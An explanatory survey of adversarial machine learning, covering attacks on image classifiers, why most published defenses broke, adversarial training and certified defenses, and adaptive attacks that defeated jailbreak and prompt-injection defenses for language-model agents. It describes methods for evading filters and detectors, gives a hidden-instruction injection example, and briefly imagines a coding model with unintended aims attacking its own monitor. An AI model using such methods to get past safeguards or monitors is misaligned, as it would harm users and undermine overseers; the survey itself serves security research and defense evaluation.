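# Attacker advantage in adversarial machine learning, and whether it carries over to conflict between AI systems

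## What does it mean to attack a machine-learning system?

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and the defenses against them. In early work from 2004, two groups of researchers showed that a sender could alter a message so that a simple spam filter let it through. The field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that image-recognition networks fail in much the same way, and it now covers chatbots and AI agents that browse the web or send email. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024.

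Some attacks corrupt the data a model learns from, and others extract private information from a trained model. The best-known attacks change only the input to a trained model.

### What a model computes

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and outputs a label. A photograph enters as a long list of pixel brightnesses. The classifier multiplies these by numbers called weights and adds up the results, repeating this through many layers if it is a deep network. This produces a score for each possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. To set the weights, developers run the classifier on many labeled images and compute a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. They then nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many times. This is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the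 list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight.

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of internet text. Later they train it on sample answers and on human preferences between replies. The model learns to refuse certain requests mostly in this later stage, though it may still be able to fulfill them because of its earlier training.

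### The attack as an optimization problem

Training holds the data fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it. In lecture notes from MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set out the two problems in the same notation:

$$\text{training:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

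Here x is the input, y the correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, and δ the attacker's change to the input, usually called the perturbation. The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a pig with a picture of an airliner, and the answer "airliner" would be correct. The limit is a rough stand-in for the requirement that a person still sees a pig.

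Solving the attacker's problem approximately takes little computation. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the slopes after each one, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Both methods reuse the calculation that training depends on.

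The formula also suggests a defense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, nested one problem inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum and the developer solves the outer minimum; 𝔼 is the average over the data. In practice, the developer repeatedly generates attacks against the current weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those attacks, a process called adversarial training. If the loss were close to zero for every permitted change to an input, no permitted attack on that input could work.

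It is usually impossible to compute the inner maximum exactly, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An evaluator knows only the most damaging input found so far, and a better search may find a worse one. Random testing is a poor substitute because if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

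Attackers of language models search by trial and error because a token cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a reply contains help the model should have refused, so attackers use substitutes, such as the probability that the reply opens with agreement, or a score from a second model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a loop common to most such attacks, in which the attacker proposes some prompts, scores the results, keeps the best prompts and revises them. A person who rewords a request until a chatbot complies is running the same loop by hand.

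### A linear example

One of the simplest classifiers multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose its inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 grayscale image, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that for one picture of a cat the total is 1.5.

The attacker subtracts 0.02 from the brightness of each pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.02 to the brightness of each pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the answer becomes "dog". On an ordinary digital image, with 255 steps of brightness, each pixel has changed by about five steps.

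*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. The score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change per input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Because the limit on the change to each pixel doesn't depend on image size, the total effect grows with the number of pixels. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the attacker could have moved the score by only 0.02.

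Random noise of the same size has little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.02, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02 (0.0002 times the square root of 10,000). That is a hundredth of what the attacker achieves, so good performance on grainy photographs is weak evidence that a system can withstand a computed change. The attacker also didn't need the full 0.02. The break-even point is the score divided by the summed size of the weights, or 1.5 / 100 = 0.015 per pixel. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the general condition that small adversarial changes are possible when the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights.

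Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the linear example explains their failures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and pointed to the success of their one-step attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise and found it false, because networks are less linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in a random direction. The arithmetic still shows how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

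### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). In Carlini's illustration, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the same classifier labels the photograph guacamole with 99% confidence.

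A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a pupil might ask a homework tutor that must not hand out final answers to write a short story in which a teacher reads the answers aloud. If the tutor writes the story with the answers in it, the pupil's request is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

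A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, which redirect the agent against its user's wishes. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a recipe page that contains a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI systems to recommend the author's cookbook. The assistant then ends its summary with an advertisement for the book. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the web page as a single stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection and compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

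In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, who may never learn of it. Neither attack has to be small or invisible, so the limit ε from the image problem has no obvious counterpart in text.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Whether a defense works depends on the attacker it faces. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the linear example, the attacker wants the model to output any wrong label, knows every weight, and can change each pixel by up to 0.02. Carlini and colleagues insist that critics judge a defense under its stated threat model. An attack that needs a change of 0.05 does not refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 0.02, though it may show that the claim has little practical value.

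An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and internals and compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services return a probability for each possible token or label, while others return only the finished text, which gives the attacker much less information to guide a search. Black-box access is still enough for many attacks. Recent black-box methods against image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

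Researchers usually test defenses against an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume their design will leak and make security depend on something like a key, which the owner can replace and an outsider cannot work out. Researchers also tend to give the attacker plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. That is a sensible way to test a defense, but it leaves the resources an attacker needs largely unmeasured.

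An attacker without access to the target model can develop an attack on a different model and try it on the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed against. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial images of handwritten digits against one small network and fed them to another with a different number of units. The second network misread 20.3% of them, but larger random noise caused it no errors. An attacker can likewise develop a prompt on a language model whose weights anyone can download and then try it on a commercial one.

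An attack can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, regardless of the defense. The standard example is a list of last year's jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is designed or revised to beat a particular defense. Because old attacks were tuned against old defenses, a new defense may stop them without being strong. Most published defenses that looked strong against static attacks later fell to adaptive ones.

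### Counting successes

Studies usually report an attack success rate. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) gives the common definition as the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, but notes that usage varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are instead the share of forbidden requests for which at least one of several tries worked. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

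The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 tries per request and its rival scored 31% with one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to an older Meta model, Llama 2 7B. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate with one try per request. With 50 tries per request and a setting that makes replies more random, the rate was 83% without a jailbreak. Both rates are inflated because some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. Rates from different threat models are no easier to compare, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, advises against comparing them.

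A person, or more often another model, must also judge whether each reply was a success. Suppose an attack works half the time, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes. These errors are false positives, which are harmless cases that a detector marks as harmful. The measured success rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%.

False positives also limit what a defense can do. A filter that blocks every message stops every attack but is useless. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless messages, somebody has to deal with 10,000 false alarms.

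### Three kinds of AI against AI

A person can use one AI to attack another. Usually, an attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge model scores the answers so that the attacker model can improve. The attacker model is a tool here, because a human picks the target and decides how long to keep going.

Two AI agents may also act for owners with opposed interests. For example, a buyer's agent may bargain with a seller's agent, with each reading text the other wrote. Either owner could profit from a prompt injection that makes the other's agent concede. Each owner can inspect the results and change its own agent or defenses before the next deal.

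The remaining case involves no outside attacker. A monitor is an AI system that checks another system's inputs, outputs or reasoning. It is one kind of safeguard, which is any technical measure designed to stop an AI system from causing harm. Suppose a company has one of its models write software and another inspect the code before it runs. If training gave the first model an aim its developer never intended, the code it writes may be an attack on the monitor. Such monitors are open to attack, and NIST warns that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they check.

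Nearly all the evidence about attack and defense comes from people attacking models, lately using AI as a tool. These people could usually choose the target, try again after a failure, and study what had gone wrong. It is unclear whether the evidence also applies to agents whose owners are opponents, or to an AI system working against its own monitor.

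## What happened to defenses for image classifiers?

Researchers have studied attack and defense longest on image classifiers. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues each showed that neural networks mislabel adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. Earlier work had mostly dealt with linear classifiers, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). Over the next few years, researchers proposed many defenses meant to make networks label altered images correctly. Most failed, and some researchers tried instead to detect the images and refuse to label them, which looked easier.

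### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose any. Three used a second neural network trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Five looked for statistical oddities in the pixels or in the classifier's internal values. Of the last two, one blurred the image in the hope that an attack would stop working, and the other added randomness to the classifier in the hope that its answers to an altered image would vary.

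The tests used two standard collections of small images. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits in grayscale. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes.

Some detectors did badly even when the attacker didn't know they were there, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack algorithm than the original papers had. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of the stronger ones, and at that setting it flagged 28% of natural images. All ten detectors failed when the attacker knew exactly how they worked. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

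The usual attack was to treat the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra label, "adversarial". The attacker then searched as usual for a small change to the image that produced a wrong label other than "adversarial". One detector had caught 98% of attacks on images of digits when the attacker didn't know about it. The combined search beat it every time, with changes only about 10% larger than without the detector. The detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst.

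One detector almost withstood attack. It switched off random parts of the classifier, ran the image through many times, and flagged the image if the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for this detector failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They realized their loss function was guiding the search poorly, replaced it with one averaged over many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector worked fairly well. On CIFAR-10, the detector did force them to alter images about five times as much, though people still couldn't see the changes.

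### How a weak defense can look strong

By 2018, researchers routinely tested defenses against attacks that take many gradient steps, and several new defenses seemed to pass. Many of them passed because of gradient masking, in which a defense disrupts the gradients an attack relies on without fixing the classifier's mistakes.

The earlier linear classifier, with 10,000 pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01, gave a picture of a cat a score of 1.5. Its developer could add a step that rounds every brightness to the nearest tenth before classification. An attack program would then compute how the score changes if one pixel goes from 0.520 to 0.521. Both values round to 0.5, so the score doesn't change and the slope is zero. The same holds for nearly every other pixel. The program finds no direction in which to change the picture and leaves it as it was, so the tester records that the attack failed.

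Suppose the attacker ignores the rounding and shifts every pixel by 0.02 against the sign of its weight, as before. The rounding thresholds are 0.1 apart, so if the brightnesses are evenly spread, about one pixel in five, or 2,000 pixels, crosses a threshold. Each of these pixels changes by a full 0.1 after rounding, which lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Together they lower it by 2.0, the same as without the defense, so the classifier still answers "dog".

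Attackers get around such defenses in practice in more or less this way. They run the real defense when they compute the classifier's answer, but when they compute slopes they replace it with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. For a rounding step, the substitute can simply leave the values unrounded. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The paper uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design, and it identifies two other causes besides steps like rounding. A defense that alters the image at random gives a different slope on every run, so the attacker averages the slopes over many runs. A defense that passes the image through a very long chain of calculations can make the slopes vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the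 problem to remove the chain.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defenses that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, turned each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each color value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. Another defense resized and padded each image at random, and its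 developers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging the slopes over many such choices cut its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The partially broken defense was for handwritten digits, and the attack on it worked 45% of the time.

Masking often shows up in a defense's own test results. In the paper on thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack, which has full access to the defended model, only cut it to 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as one large step working better than many small ones, or random guessing finding adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.

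### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

Testing habits improved after this. Almost no defense papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). To see whether this meant the newer defenses were sound, they attacked thirteen from three leading conferences and reduced the performance of every one to well below what had been claimed. The developers of twelve defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

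One defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so even slight changes to the input made the output change abruptly. Its developers designed it this way to make gradients useless to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defense, with a claimed accuracy of 57%, combined the answers of several networks. Its code contained two operations that cancel out mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and tuned their attack, accuracy fell below 5%.

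A third example is a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. Its developers claimed it caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes that gave an image the same internal scores as a natural picture of something else, and the detector caught none of the resulting images. The sensitivity to noise came from the older attack algorithms, which were designed for either very high confidence or the smallest possible change.

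Breaking these defenses required no new attack techniques. In their own tests, the developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense or stopped an attack too soon (one paper ran several of its attacks for only ten steps). Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

### The minus sign

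The same mistakes turned up again in 2024. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The developers' own attack raised its accuracy to 100% on the images tested, when an attack should lower it. Carlini then changed one character in the code so that the attack stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to about 5%.

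The talk doesn't name the defense, but the details match Sabre, which filters images before classifying them. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes four rounds of attack and repair:

- In the first release, the test code replaced Sabre's real slopes with a cruder estimate. Carlini removed the replacement and accuracy fell to 0%.
- The developers added a rounding step, with a smooth stand-in so that slopes would exist. A bug made those slopes point the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini fixed this with one line, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.
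- The next version rounded without any stand-in, so the slopes were zero and the measured accuracy was 90%. Carlini turned the rounding off during the search and on again for the final test, and accuracy was 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding. Here a minus sign was enough to cut accuracy to 4%. Carlini did not establish why the slopes pointed backward.

The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy on one test in which an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn every picture into the same gray square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The developers answered that this was true in theory but did not guarantee that any attack would find such a change. They also said that attacks designed specifically against Sabre were outside the paper's scope, and that their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients.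 Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute a gradient can also choose not to use it.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 kept their claimed accuracy, and both were forms of adversarial training. The claimed accuracy of one was only about 15%, against changes half the usual size. The other, by Mądry and colleagues, trains a network on the most damaging changes that projected gradient descent can find.

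The method depends on how close this search comes to the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that other attacks that use only gradients would be unlikely to find anything much worse. They had no proof, and acknowledged that rare, much worse inputs might exist.

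Their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below what was claimed. After years of better attacks, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists the CIFAR-10 network at 44.04%. Most other defenses of the time lost much more than these two points.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, about eight times as much per weight update if each attack takes seven steps. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Adversarially trained networks then do somewhat worse on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench* that they score about eight points lower on CIFAR-10, on average, than similar undefended networks.

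The protection is also narrow, because the network learns to resist the changes it trained on. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small test in its software guide, using 1,000 images under heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network labeled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labeled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case. The foggy images come from a collection that covers different kinds of image damage, and adversarial training helps on average across them.

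### Certified defenses

Someone may always find a better attack on an adversarially trained network. A certified defense uses a mathematical proof to rule this out for a defined set of changes to the image. Randomized smoothing is one way to get such a proof, and it works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and outputs the most common label.

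Suppose 99% of the noisy copies come out as "cat". If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, most of the noisy copies of the shifted image are ones that the noise could easily have produced from the original. The share of "cat" answers therefore can't fall very far. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) works this out for noise that follows a bell curve. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the label "cat", then no change smaller than

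$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of the bell curve lies below; for p = 0.99 it is 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "cat" and "not cat" that lies squarely across the attacker's path. Moving the image toward the boundary by a distance d has the same effect as sliding the bell curve by d/σ, and the majority flips when p reaches one half.

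The same reasoning applies to data other than images and to noise other than Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states it as a general limit on how much the probability of any yes-or-no result can change when one random distribution replaces a similar one. The guarantee from smoothing holds however the attacker searches, whereas some of the defenses broken in 2018 also used randomness but depended on the attacker failing to find useful gradients.

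The guaranteed distance is short, though. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), and an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255, the usual limit in tests on these images, moves the image a distance of about 1.74. To guarantee that distance with the same noise, the classifier would have to label all but about two in a trillion noisy copies "cat". Nobody can check this by sampling, because even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident only of a distance of about 0.95. With three times as much noise, 99% agreement would be enough, but brightness runs only from 0 to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 hides most of the picture.

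Other certified defenses bound the network's output directly, without added noise. One such network on RobustBench, from 2020, provably labels 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any permitted change. The leaderboard's standard attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But the network labels only 44.73% of images correctly when nobody is attacking it. Like any certificate, this one also doesn't cover changes outside the defined set, such as a larger change or a rotated image.

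### The plateau

The RobustBench leaderboard tests each entry with AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks. A fixed set of attacks can't replace attacks designed for a particular defense, so Croce and colleagues restrict which defenses may enter. They exclude defenses that produce zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization while classifying, unless the defense comes with a proof of robustness. If somebody finds a better attack on an entry, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy.

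The table gives the best CIFAR-10 result up to each year, for changes of up to 8/255 per color value, from the leaderboard as of April 2026.

| Year | Accuracy on ordinary images | Best known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | no new best | no new best |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
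| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy under attack rose by almost 22 percentage points from 2018 to 2020 and by about 8 points over the next four years. In the talk, Carlini recalled being fairly optimistic in 2020, when extending the results in a straight line gave about 90% by 2024. The later gains also took a lot of extra data. The current leader was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, while the test's whole collection has 60,000. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with a hundred kinds of object, the highest accuracy under attack listed on RobustBench is 42.66%.

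The leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024, and Bunzel found none either in a survey published in July 2026. The lack of progress since then may mean that researchers lost interest in the test, so it is weak evidence that they tried and failed. Lost interest doesn't explain the results from 2020 to 2024, when researchers submitted dozens of new entries.

Gradient masking still distorts some results. One 2024 entry scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that used BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. A 2021 entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers tried adversarial images made for a related model.

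Old attacks still work on commercial products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent on freely downloadable image models to alter pictures, then showed the pictures to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other commercial systems. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The companies don't publish what protection they use for images, so these results are evidence about what they deploy, and the best published defenses might do better.

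### What a count of broken defenses can show

The three surveys covered 32 defenses, and only the two based on adversarial training kept their claimed accuracy. A bias toward easy targets probably explains little of this result. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Athalye and colleagues took every defense at one conference that fit their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of ideas, and say they published the results for all the defenses they initially selected. But Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses that came with proofs, so the count doesn't show how well certified methods hold up.

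The number of broken defenses is better evidence of how reliable the claims in defense papers are than of how much protection is possible. A defense counts as broken once somebody shows that its stated accuracy was too high, even if it still makes attacks harder. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas they defeated may have merit. Many of the failures also came from poor testing, which would produce a long list of broken defenses whether or not good ones exist.

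For that reason the plateau is the stronger evidence. Carlini cites it in response to the complaint about easy targets, because it shows up in the field's best results. The leading CIFAR-10 model labels 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An attacker can therefore still cause errors on about one in five images that the model would otherwise get right, by changing pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255. The field has reached this point after thousands of papers on a task that Carlini says any five-year-old can do.

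Those figures assume an attacker who sees every weight, can change any pixel, and has plenty of computing time. Carlini concedes that the field may have set itself too hard a problem. Attackers with less access do worse. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against attackers who could see its weights, and 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other models.

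## Did defenses for language models do better?

Defenses for language models have not done better so far. Many developers tested them the way image researchers had tested theirs in 2017, by running a fixed list of old attacks and counting how many got through. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a study of twelve of these defenses in which they chose and tuned an attack for each one. The attacks broke all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the study later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer-security conference.

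### The twelve defenses

Three of the twelve defenses change only the prompt. Two are meant to stop prompt injection: Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. The third, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. It adds text that its developers optimized by gradient search to make a model refuse harmful requests.

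Three more defenses train the model on known attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach it to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. Circuit Breakers trains it to disrupt the internal activations that would otherwise lead to a harmful answer.

Four of the defenses are filters, separate classifiers that block any text that looks like an attack. They are PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from the company Protect AI.

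The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the text it read must have caused the action, and MELON raises an alarm.

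### How the attacks searched

All the attacks used the loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the best and revising. They differed in who or what proposed the inputs.

Gradient attacks work on text much as they do on images, but far less efficiently. The best-known one, GCG, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues found such attacks unreliable and used one only against the defense RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

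In each session of the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes an attack in each of five rounds, and after each round it receives the defended system's response and a score. After 32 sessions on a target, the software adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make a model replace its user's task with a different one, such as spotting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as high as with no defense.

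The search attack keeps a pool of candidate injections and uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write improved versions of them. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a result of "failed" alone would not show which attempts to build on. Nasr and colleagues ran the attack on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent reads messages and calendar entries and can send email or change files. They picked 80 scenarios and allowed up to 800 queries in each. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an injection worked. The "fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard injection text, and "ordinary tasks" is the share of users' requests that the agent completed.

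| Defense | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
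| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard lowered the search's success rate by much more than ten percentage points, and it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The search succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini, but it still worked in 75% of scenarios without a defense. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a developer who tested only that model and attack could have reported that a defense worked perfectly when it had no effect.

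Keeping MELON's workings secret added little protection. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with it.

Training on known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the fixed attack succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. These defenses mostly learned from examples prepared in advance, unlike the adversarial training that held up for images. Nasr and colleagues think this is why the protection didn't extend to new attacks.

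### People did better than programs

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections, watched how the agent reacted, and tried again, without knowing whether a defense was in place. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

That compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. Still, the result differs from image attacks, where simple programs did far better than any person could. Testing a language-model defense only with software may miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

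The contest also shows that judging a defense by whether any attack succeeds can give a different result from judging it by how often attacks succeed. On one task, 11.1% of the injections sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode worked when it had no defense, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. MELON counts as broken because some injections worked, but it made success much rarer on this model. On the same task, one version of GPT-5 did slightly worse with MELON, with 2.4% of injections working compared with 1.9% without it. In a different challenge, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash worked 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it. These rates are rough because the contest rewarded short injections, and people often resubmitted trimmed versions of ones that had already worked.

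### Eight defenses against prompt injection

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reported a similar result for eight defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases in which hidden text contained instructions for an agent to do something harmful, such as making a payment or sending private data to the attacker. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker could see all the weights. Every defense they tested on each model failed more than half the time.

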